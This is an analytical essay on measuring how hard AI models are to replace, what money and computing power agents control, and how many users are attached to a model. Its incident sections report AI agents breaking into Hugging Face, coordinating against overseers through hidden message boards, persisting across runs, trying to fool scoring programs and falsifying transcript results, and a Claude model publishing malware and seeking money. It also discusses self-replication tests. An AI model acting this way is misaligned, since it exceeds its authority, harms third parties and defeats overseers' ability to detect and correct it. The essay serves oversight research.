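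A firm that rents its model and harness as one product has to replace both, while a firm that owns its harness might be able to keep almost everything except the model. The Financial Stability Board expects that agentic services, which connect to many business tools, could increase reliance on the companies that develop them. It also describes large technology companies that combine chips, cloud services and models, sometimes with prices or conditions that discourage customers from using competitors' products. Customers may get cheaper and faster service in return, so a long replacement time doesn't necessarily mean that a firm was careless.

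The best-known public proxy for replacement time is a comparison of rival models. The Financial Stability Board suggests using the relative cost and performance of popular AI services, taken from public leaderboards, as one indicator of how easily firms could switch. This comparison shows whether a suitable alternative exists, but it is weak evidence of how soon a given bank could use it. A bank might need nine months to move between two models with identical scores and prices because it has built hundreds of internal procedures around the behavior of the first.

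Firms also tend to estimate replacement time as if they would be the only ones switching. If a widely used model disappeared, all its customers would want the same alternatives at once. Members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed how having computing capacity and specialist expertise concentrated in a few providers could limit firms' ability to respond to such a disruption. A bank that could switch in two days on its own might wait weeks for capacity if two hundred other firms were switching too.

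Spreading work across more models does not always help. The Financial Stability Board warns that institutions with too many providers may find their systems complex and difficult to manage. A bank could lower its concentration index by giving each of ten functions to a different model, yet have nobody on staff who knows how to replace any of them. It might be safer with one main model and a substitute it has practiced switching to, even though its index would be much higher.

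### Whose leverage it is

An AI system gains leverage from an institution's dependence only if the institution would lose a lot by switching it off. Suppose two banks each have a dependence share of 60% on the same model. Both suspect that it is deliberately letting some fraudulent payments through, and each expects to lose $20 million if it keeps the model. Switching it off would cost each bank $1 million a day in manual checks and delayed payments until a replacement is ready. The first bank needs two days to replace the model, so it switches it off at a cost of $2 million. The second needs nine months, which would cost about $270 million, so it keeps the model and tries to limit the damage.

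The model benefits from the second bank's position, since it keeps running when it otherwise would not, but it may have done nothing to cause this. By Dahl's measure, the model exercises power only if something it does changes the bank's decision. For instance, it might discourage the staff from testing a substitute, or make its work so hard to follow that nobody else could take over. Investigators should therefore examine why replacing the model takes so long, as well as how long it takes.

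As with the hospital's supplier, the provider is usually better placed than the model to use the leverage, for instance by raising the price. The provider can also replace the model itself. If it swaps in new weights over a weekend and the bank's functions keep running, the bank depended much more on the provider than on the old model. Frequent updates at short notice inconvenience customers, but they suggest that many functions keep working after a change of weights when the provider manages it.

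Customers' dependence on a model can protect it even from its own developer. If the developer wants to withdraw the model, customers might resist, and a government might ask the developer to keep the service running so that payments do not stop.

AI companies may be the most important case, because the developer is also the customer. As noted earlier, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. If a company wanted to withdraw a model from its own research, it would have no outside supplier to hold responsible or ask for help, and it might need the model it distrusted to build a replacement. An older model could fill in, though perhaps slowly. A register of critical functions should therefore include the developer's own research, security monitoring and incident response, and state how long it would take to get each one running without the current model.

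According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, having options for replacing an AI helps keep delegation from becoming disempowerment. Replacement time is also a way to check whether people who delegate work to AI still have those options. A contract may let a hospital cancel its model tomorrow, but that right is of little use if cancelling would close the emergency department for six months.

### What financial authorities record

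Financial authorities already track suppliers whose failure could harm many banks at once, and have begun to extend this tracking to AI. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on AI adoption, usually by sending questionnaires to firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. A few asked which AI applications were critical. The Board found little evidence that any examined in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

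The Board's own list of possible indicators goes much further. It includes registers of critical AI services, the number of critical services that depend on one provider or a closely connected group, and the share of the financial sector's assets held by institutions whose critical operations use outside AI. It also includes estimates of the cost and time needed to switch. Together, these would provide most of the information that the bank in the example had to find for itself.

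The Financial Stability Board proposes recording how many institutions use each widely used pre-trained model. It lists this count under the risk that similar models will lead institutions to buy and sell at the same time. The count would also help to measure dependence if authorities combined it with information on what each institution uses the model for. The Board leaves national authorities to choose which of its proposals to adopt.

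The richest public data come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI. The Bank of England's pages for the third survey (2024) and the fourth (2026) are both titled *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The 2022 and 2024 figures below come from the third survey and the Financial Stability Board, and the 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
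|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI use cases or systems supplied by third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | – | about 75% | 79% |

The 2024 figure of 18% and the 2026 figure of 54% are not strictly comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two years. Most of the detailed 2026 findings are based on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, out of 196 that responded. The results describe those firms rather than the whole sector. The wording of the provider question also seems to have changed, since the 2024 figure is a share of "named providers" and the 2026 figure covers providers of model APIs, the connections through which other software uses a model.

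Even a consistent series would not show the dependence share. If three providers together have 54%, the largest could have anywhere from 18% (if all three are equal) to nearly 54%, and the concentration index could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.29. The 2026 figure also counts relationships with providers, so a provider that helps a bank write newsletters adds as much to the total as one that screens its payments.

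These shares also don't show which models are in use. If a provider offers a dozen models, its share overstates dependence on any one of them. Provider shares can also understate dependence on a model if several providers resell it. A bank that uses a developer's model through a cloud company could reasonably name either company as its provider on a questionnaire. Regulators could resolve this by also asking for the name and version of the model underlying each critical system.

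According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the survey, firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Untested plans are a weak basis for estimating replacement time, because the important delays are often ones nobody anticipated. The ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of all high-materiality AI systems, according to the same summary. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about the most important dependencies from detailed tests at fairly few firms.

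So far AI appears to do little critical work without human involvement. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend actions that people then decide on and carry out. A bank whose staff already do this may find it easier to continue without the model, provided they can still do the whole job, which the survey figures on autonomy do not show.

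The UK's Critical Third Parties regime also lets regulators directly oversee companies on which key parts of the financial system depend. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that these powers were still unused and that the chair of parliament's Treasury Committee could not understand the delay. The government expected to make its first decisions on which companies to designate that year, but would not say which it was considering. Designation would apply to suppliers, so regulators would still have to ask each one which models its critical services used.

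### Borrowing from the scoring of banks

Regulators faced a similar measurement problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when they wanted to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, devised a score with five equally weighted categories: a bank's size, its connections with other institutions, its cross-border activity, its complexity and how hard its services would be to replace. In each category, a bank's score is essentially its share of the total for a large sample of banks. Banks with high overall scores must hold extra capital.

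The substitutability category is the most relevant to AI. It covers services that customers would struggle to get elsewhere if a bank failed, such as processing payments and holding investors' securities in custody. A bank that handles a large share of the world's payments scores highly even if its balance sheet is modest. An equivalent score for an AI model could include its share of critical work, how many important institutions use it and how many sectors it operates in.

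The Basel category infers how hard replacement would be from market share and does not measure how long it would take. A model that does 60% of an industry's critical work is easy to replace if every customer has tested an alternative, while one that does only 5% might be irreplaceable for the hospitals that use it. An AI score would therefore need to include replacement times measured in tests.

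The Basel Committee also capped a bank's substitutability score at 5% of the sample total, because the category had a larger effect on some banks than the committee had intended. Suppose a bank has 4% of the total in each of the other four categories and 12% in substitutability. Its overall score would be 5.6% without the cap and 4.2% with it. The cap may make sense for setting capital requirements, since it prevents one category from dominating. A score for AI dependence should omit it, because the score is supposed to detect models that are exceptionally hard to replace.

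Scores based on shares also don't measure total reliance on AI. If every bank doubled the critical work it gave to AI and the division among models stayed the same, no model's score would change. Regulators would therefore need to publish the total amount of AI-dependent critical work alongside the scores. They would also need to vary or conceal the measurement dates, because a firm could send work to a second model for the week of the census, in the same way that a bank can improve its score by reducing certain activities just before the reporting date.

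The Basel method is a good template mostly because of how it collects data. Large banks fill in the same form with the same definitions, so supervisors can add the answers together. An AI version would need a common list of critical functions and a common way of naming models. The Financial Stability Board says inconsistent definitions are one of the main obstacles to monitoring AI today, and several of its members suggested reducing surveys to a few high-value questions. Questions about the function, model, version, weight and tested replacement time would fit on one page.

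### Evidence from outages and forced switches

An outage shows which functions are using a model at the time, including some that no register lists. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that the Financial Stability Board cites, used ChatGPT outages in this way. It found that outages were robustly associated with trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buyers' and sellers' offer prices. If trading changes when ChatGPT is unavailable, some investors are presumably relying on it.

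A slowdown during an outage is evidence of use, and perhaps of habit, but not of critical dependence. An investor who cannot consult a chatbot may wait until the afternoon. A short outage also ends before most customers have reason to switch, so it cannot show how long a full replacement would take. The main value of this evidence is that nobody has to volunteer it. A regulator could compare the functions that slowed down during an outage with the list a firm had supplied, and ask about any that were missing.

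It is easier to learn how long replacement takes from cases in which a customer permanently loses access to a model because of a contract dispute, a government order or the supplier's bankruptcy. The record should include the date access ended, the date each function again met its required standard, and what the customer did in between. Otherwise, a department that abandoned a task within a week would look more resilient than one that took a month to move the task successfully.

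Planned retirements are less dramatic and probably more common. When a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, its customers have to switch by a known date. The time they take may overstate the replacement time, because a firm with six months' notice may do nothing for the first five. But a firm that misses the deadline or asks for an extension is having real difficulty switching. If most customers move to the same developer's next model, we learn little from the retirement about how long they would need to leave that developer.

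A firm can get better evidence by deliberately switching a model off at a quiet time, with staff ready to step in. It could start with one branch or a small fraction of its payments. Running the substitute alongside the current model is safer still, but may hide a dependence if the substitute uses data that the current model has prepared. The test should therefore cut off the current model's outputs as well as its access. It should also involve the people who would be on duty in a real emergency, since a specialist team brought in for the exercise might work much faster than the normal night shift could.

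## Measuring the money and computing power agents control

Even a model that customers cannot quickly replace runs on machines that other people own and pay for. An agent that could pay for its own machines would be harder to switch off. To judge how close any agent is to doing this, an analyst needs to know how much money and computing power it controls, and how much of that its principals could take back.

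### Permission, custody and ownership

An agent has permission to spend money when somebody lets it make payments, usually up to a limit. It has custody when it controls the funds in practice, for example by being the only one with the keys to a wallet. Legal ownership is separate from both, and the owner is whichever person or organisation a court would recognise.

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $1 million from its bank account. A second agent has $40,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, and no person has a copy of the keys. If both principals withdraw permission, the agents keep control of only the $40,000. A court might order that money returned to the person who set the agent up, but nobody could carry out the order without the keys. Together the agents control $1.04 million, but less than 4% of it is independent.

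Many agent wallets work like a company account that the agent is allowed to spend from. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that unilateral control through a private key is a poor fit for autonomous agents, and that their wallets should instead have spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and a way to revoke access in an emergency. It recommends placing these limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still hold if the software directing the agent misbehaves. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes one commercial service, Turnkey, which keeps the keys in protected hardware, so the agent never holds them, and checks each payment against the customer's rules before signing it. Because a wallet in an agent's name may only be a permission to spend, the analyst has to find out who else can sign, who can change the rules and who can recover the keys.

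It is technically possible for an agent to hold the only keys to its wallet. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that an agent can generate its keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), an agent called tee_hee_he held the only keys to its own account and wallet, which locked out its developers for a set period.

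*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes companies' claims that wallets make agents autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for approval, but even if the developers are locked out of the wallet, the operator can still shut down the model or the server it runs on. If the agent with $40,000 were shut down this way, neither the agent nor its principal could use the money. The survival test should therefore record both whether the principal can recover the money in each wallet and whether the agent can go on spending it. Money that neither can use is a loss to the principal but adds nothing to an AI's power base.

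People usually put agents on this kind of infrastructure to make money, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out, and they keep the owner's keys so that they can collect it. The paper also speculates about what happens to such agents when their principals die. If nobody else has the owner's keys, a revocable holding could become independent without the agent having done anything. A register of custody should therefore list who could revoke each agent's access if its principal could not.

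Andy Ayrey, who created Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own Twitter account, said that he controlled the bot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. The headline of The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* confuses the bot's fame with custody of money. The October 2024 article described how a token associated with the bot fell by almost 60% after the bot made a typo. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* later relayed Ayrey's announcement that a foundation would manage the wallet, with the eventual aim of making the bot autonomous. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reported that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another token. The bot may have been able to influence markets by posting, but on this evidence it did not have custody of any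 assets.

### What $40,000 would buy

The same balance can matter a great deal or very little depending on how long it could keep an agent running. The calculation needs the price of renting a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, and the number of GPUs that one copy of the model needs:

T = B / (np − r)

A copy of an AI system that spends more on GPUs than it earns can run for T = B / (np − r) hours, where B is its balance, n is the number of GPUs it needs, p is the hourly price of each and r is what it earns per hour. For example, if a GPU rents for $2 an hour and a copy needs eight, a copy with $40,000 and no earnings can run for 2,500 hours, or about 104 days. If the rental price is $4 an hour, it can run for 52 days. Since rental prices change, any published figure should include the price used and its date.

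Earnings can greatly extend how long the copy runs. If it earns $10 an hour, it uses only $6 of its savings each hour, and the $40,000 lasts about nine months. If it earns $16 an hour, it can run indefinitely, and its original balance hardly matters. An analyst who recorded only balances would miss this, because an agent that spends its income as fast as it arrives may never have more than a few dollars.

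An agent might not need a bank account to do any of this. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that agents have trouble using ordinary banks because they have no legal identity, but that some services already sell access to models and cloud computing for cryptocurrency. It also describes a setup where each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and passes its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Anyone adding up the copies' holdings would need to count the shared wallet only once, and treat it as the developer's if the developer can empty it.

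The purchasing agent's $1 million would pay for 62,500 hours, or about seven years, at the same rates, but the company can cancel the budget as soon as it notices something wrong. The agent could put some of the money out of the company's reach, for example by paying $40,000 into a wallet that only the agent can open. Such a transfer is more informative than either agent's balance. The company's accounts would show an ordinary payment to a supplier, so detecting the transfer requires knowing who controls the wallet.

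### Payments that agents may or may not be making

The best public data on agents' spending come from x402, a protocol for making payments within an ordinary web request. A program requests data from a server, the server returns a price, and the program signs a payment. A company called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee. Payment is almost always in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. The protocol has handled hundreds of millions of payments, which its supporters often cite as proof that an economy of AI agents already exists.

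In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The number of payments is easy to inflate because the facilitator pays the fees and the blockchain does not record who controls each wallet. They estimate that reproducing the entire count would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would also pay.

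The usual methods for detecting fake trading do not work well here. Investigators normally look for automatic payments in identical amounts at all hours, but a genuine agent that buys data for a tenth of a cent per request behaves in exactly this way. Ling and colleagues instead traced whether money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They linked wallets that had the same source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses, and sorted the payments into three classes:

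| Class | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money goes outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Some of the internal payments may be real purchases, because a legitimate company might fund all its customers' agents from one account. If all the internal and unattributed payments were real, the genuine economy would be worth at most $20.3 million. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from a payer outside the seller's group to a service in the public catalogue. The true figure could be anywhere between these two amounts, and Ling and colleagues do not think blockchain data can narrow the range.

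In one of the largest groups, a funder distributed $10,000 among 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder, so counting the flow as agents' wealth would mean counting the same dollars dozens of times. The number of wallets is also a poor guide to the number of actors. The 112 busiest paying wallets account for half of all payments on Base, but when Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, three operators accounted for half.

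Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI, because a simple scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). Hodge, who works for TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain analysis, found $52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025. About half, $25.6 million, remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Using a loose and a strict test for whether a payer was an agent, Hodge judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder was agentic, or $154,000 to $1.9 million in well over a year. Both tests treat varied prices as a sign of an agent, so they would miss one that bought the same thing repeatedly.

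Other totals are far larger or smaller, mostly because they count different things. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers every payment on five blockchains that uses the same signing method as x402, whether or not a known x402 facilitator handled it. Almost nine tenths of the money went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains, and without that contract the August total was $317 million. Ling and colleagues' total for Base would have been $772 million if they had not restricted it to known facilitators. A16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a firm that invests in the industry, compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed payments that went in circles.

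| Source | Coverage | Unfiltered total | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million |
| Hodge | Three blockchains since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $0.15–1.9 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million |
| A16z crypto | 30 days | $24 million | $1.6 million |

The filters also have different purposes. Hodge tries to isolate agents, while Bitquery's $317 million still includes shops, trading venues and people moving their own savings. The Machine Payments Protocol, a much smaller rival, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa, which contributed to the protocol.

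None of these totals measures a power base. They are flows, so even accurate totals would not show how much money agents hold at any moment, or distinguish agents with sole custody from those using a customer's account. Even an agent with sole custody could lose the use of savings it kept in USDC. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level, but Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the USDC at a particular address. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of x402 payments by value. A custody register should therefore record the asset as well as the keyholder.

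### Counting computing power

Computing power can also be grouped by who can take it back. Allocated capacity is what the operator has given an agent to do its job. Diverted capacity is the part of that allocation the agent uses for something else. Capacity outside the operator's reach is machines the operator could not switch off, such as a server the agent has rented under another name or broken into.

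Suppose a firm gives its agents 100 GPUs for a week, or 16,800 GPU-hours. One agent uses five of them for ten hours to earn cryptocurrency, which diverts 50 GPU-hours. Another uses its own money to rent one GPU elsewhere, which keeps running for 30 days after the firm shuts its agents down. This adds 720 GPU-hours outside the firm's control. The rented GPU provides a small fraction of the computing power the firm allocated, but discovering it would be much more serious than discovering the diversion, which ends with the week.

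The number of copies running at once is easy to report but is of little use without their running time. A thousand copies that each run for ten minutes provide about 167 hours of work, while a single copy running for a month provides 720. An analyst should also record whether anything survives when a copy stops, such as a saved file, an open account or a program that starts the next copy.

Large numbers of agents are now routine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a set of experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had authorised all of them, and an alarm based on the number of copies would have gone off for every large test the company ran. The warning sign was that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages when OpenAI had meant to keep them separate.

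### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in isolated environments and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

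The agents gained a lot of access but, as far as the reports show, no money. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents running their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtaining administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, and downloading four private code repositories. They also stored files in another company's customer account and used a machine that a different customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. OpenAI could not have revoked any of this access alone, but the owners could, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Capacity that an operator cannot take back may still be easy for someone else to recover, so a register should record who could do so.

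The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the captured machines only carried out the models' commands. When a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, the attack lost all its main coordinators and activity fell sharply. The agents therefore still depended on their original operator, even though it did not know what they were doing.

Agents' access inside OpenAI lasted longer than their access to Hugging Face. They gained administrator rights over an internal software store in late June, and OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to use the same type of store to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model, in a separate test, found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators again. Each run ended and a later one picked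 up what it had left, so no single agent held on to anything for three weeks. Arbel and colleagues' argument for counting cooperating agents together applies well here, because a count of each agent's holdings would have returned to zero whenever its run finished.

OpenAI's response was an unplanned version of the survival test. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents were using to communicate and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. They then found another version of the model still in use, and shut it down on 29 July. Finding and stopping that version took nine days from the initial containment, even though it was running on OpenAI's own machines and the whole organisation was involved.

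The agents' goals, in METR's account, were fairly mundane. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Agents recognised that this was outside their assignment but joined in anyway, partly because they thought it would help the others. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be working out what it could do.

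The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reached a similar view in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which assigns the summer's incidents to Level 2 of its warning scale. IST classes the intrusion as unauthorised resource acquisition, but thinks the agents were trying to complete their tasks and had no broader goal. The agents failed the tests of authorisation and need, and some of their access lasted beyond the runs in which they gained it, but they apparently had no use for it beyond the evaluation. However, Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems being willing to coordinate against the people in charge, and hundreds of these agents did so over several days. One agent sent around 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

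These findings have limits. METR's team spent six days on site and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. It could not run experiments on the main model involved, and its remit excluded events inside OpenAI after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

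OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, and the team on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led staff to unauthorised accounts, and they fixed the flaw that the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not then appreciate how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

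Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. Its reconstruction, as IST summarises it, lists about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the operator, each had part of the evidence, but OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its own systems led it to stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised.

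### An attempt to obtain money

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told so in their instructions, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

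In one of these runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish malicious software as part of its attack. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model could not find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. It then found an email provider that did not ask for a phone number, and went ahead.

The model's balance stayed at zero throughout this attempt, so a record of balances would not reveal it. The attempt is still one of the most relevant cases so far for estimating propensity, because a model with no budget decided it needed money and went looking for some. The sum would have been tiny, and the model stopped looking once it had a free alternative. This fits a system that treats money as a means to its task, rather than one that accumulates money in case it proves useful later.

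The model did gain access to real systems. Its software ran on 15 of them and was publicly available for about an hour before the registry hosting it automatically removed it. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and the model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, but it concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own in any of the runs.

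The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. In another run, an internal research model stopped when it realised that its target had no connection with the exercise. Anthropic warns against concluding much from so few cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

None of this came to light while it was happening. Anthropic found the three incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic later widened the search and found a fourth case in August, dating from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts from outside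 the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

The six runs are about one in 23,500 of those in the first review. That fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude seizes resources, because it depends on how many of the runs had a working connection and a target that the model could mistake for part of the test. The review might also have missed cases.

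### Copying itself to other machines

Neither company reported that a model had copied itself to outside machines, and Anthropic states that none of its models did so. A model that could do this would no longer depend on its operator's computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute studies the abilities this would require. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, divide the process into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, getting computing power and other resources such as money, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. The best model at the time could often rent machines and copy weights that had only simple protection, but it had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

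The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave the best models a success rate of around 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. The tests took place in controlled environments, and the Institute thought an attempt in real conditions was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure probably understates what the best systems can now do.

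A model that can do each part of the process may still fail to complete the whole. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four necessary steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four in one attempt 13% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 75% of the time, provided nobody noticed the failures and stopped it. The risk therefore depends heavily on detection, and the summer's incidents give little reason for confidence in it.

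The incidents also provide some evidence from outside the laboratory about the individual steps. OpenAI's agents gained use of other people's machines and left behind material that later agents could use, both of which are relevant to staying in operation. Mythos 5 got around an identity check and found a way to proceed when it could not get the money for a phone number. Evidence about the other steps, copying the weights and running them on stolen or rented hardware, still comes from tests. The largest models would need a lot of hardware in one place, and someone would have to pay for it or fail to notice that it was in use.

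### What each observer can see

No single organisation can see an agent's money, its computing power and the person behind it. The evidence is spread among institutions that rarely share it:

| Observer | Can usually see | Usually cannot see | Makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Balances, payments and the legal account holder | Whether a person or an agent ordered a payment | Little about individual accounts |
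| Public blockchain | Balances and transfers at every address | Who has the keys, and whether an agent uses them | Everything it records |
| Cloud provider | Machines rented, running time and who pays | Who or what directs the work | Little about individual customers |
| AI laboratory | Its own models' runs, and transcripts where it keeps them | What downloaded models do elsewhere | What it chooses to disclose |

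Banks have the best information on ownership. They know their customers' names and can freeze accounts, so they can at least establish whose money an agent is spending. But Hodge observes that controls designed for people miss agents' payments, which fall below almost every threshold for value and above almost every threshold for number. A bank could ask business customers to mark the cards and accounts that agents use, then report their number and combined limit without naming anyone.

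On a blockchain, by contrast, anyone can see how much money a wallet holds, but not whether an agent or a person controls it. Public registries let people declare that an address belongs to an agent, but Hodge reports that most participants do not use them. Some new services may collect less information than a bank would. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports that people can put agents on a marketplace run by the exchange OKX without registering for a standard account.

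The facilitators that handle x402 payments may be more useful to a regulator than the blockchain. Ling and colleagues found that the largest one handled 64% of the payments on Base, so a few companies could answer most questions about who is paying, but someone would first have to identify those companies. Bitquery traced nine tenths of recent payments on Base to 20 wallets with a single source of funds, and could not identify their owners.

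A cloud provider can measure running time precisely because it charges for it. It could also tell a developer that a machine was still active after the developer had closed the account meant to pay for it. However, a provider that sees a customer's GPUs in heavy use for a month may not know whether they are running a language model, and an intruder's work looks like the customer's own if the intruder uses a stolen credential. In the July incident, the agents used a machine that one of Modal's customers had left open, and Modal's platform was never compromised.

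Laboratories have the most detailed records, but these are not entirely reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. The cases it noticed were small experiments, and better forgeries would be harder to find. In both companies' incidents, the laboratory had transcripts of the activity well before it understood their significance. Publishing the delay between an event and its discovery would therefore reveal more about a laboratory's ability to detect problems than publishing the number of transcripts it keeps. In Anthropic's January case, the delay was about seven months.

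## Measuring how many users are attached to a model

A model with no money or servers of its own can still be hard to retire if enough people object, perhaps out of affection for it or because they rely on its advice. The user counts that AI companies often announce are a poor guide to how many people would try to stop a model's retirement.

### Four levels of attachment

An analyst should count four groups separately:

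| Level | Who belongs to it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who used the model in the past week | Account records |
| Reliant users | People who would make important decisions differently without it | Surveys, samples of conversations |
| Emotionally attached users | People who would experience its loss as a personal loss | Surveys, samples of conversations |
| Defenders | People who have done something to keep it available | Petitions, posts, complaints, cancelled subscriptions |

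A person can belong to one of the last three groups without belonging to the others. An accountant may check every decision with a model and feel nothing for it, while someone else chats with it every night and ignores its advice. A third person may sign a petition because they think companies should not withdraw products that people have paid for. Many people belong to more than one group. On the Change.org topic page *4o*, for example, a supporter of OpenAI's GPT-4o who has a spinal cord injury describes the model as both a professional writing partner and a treasured family member.

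We can estimate the number of defenders from the number of users with a simple product:

D = U × s × a

The number of users who would act to defend a model can be estimated as U × s × a, where U is the number of users, s is the share who are reliant on the model or emotionally attached to it, and a is the share of those who would act. Suppose a search assistant has 500 million users, of whom 0.1% are attached, and 1% of the attached would act. It has 5,000 defenders. A companion app with 2 million users, of whom 20% are attached and 10% of those would act, has 40,000. The app has eight times as many defenders with 1/250 of the users because s and a can vary widely between products. The formula leaves out people who would act without being attached.

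### How many people show signs of emotional attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate for the third level. It estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025), so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

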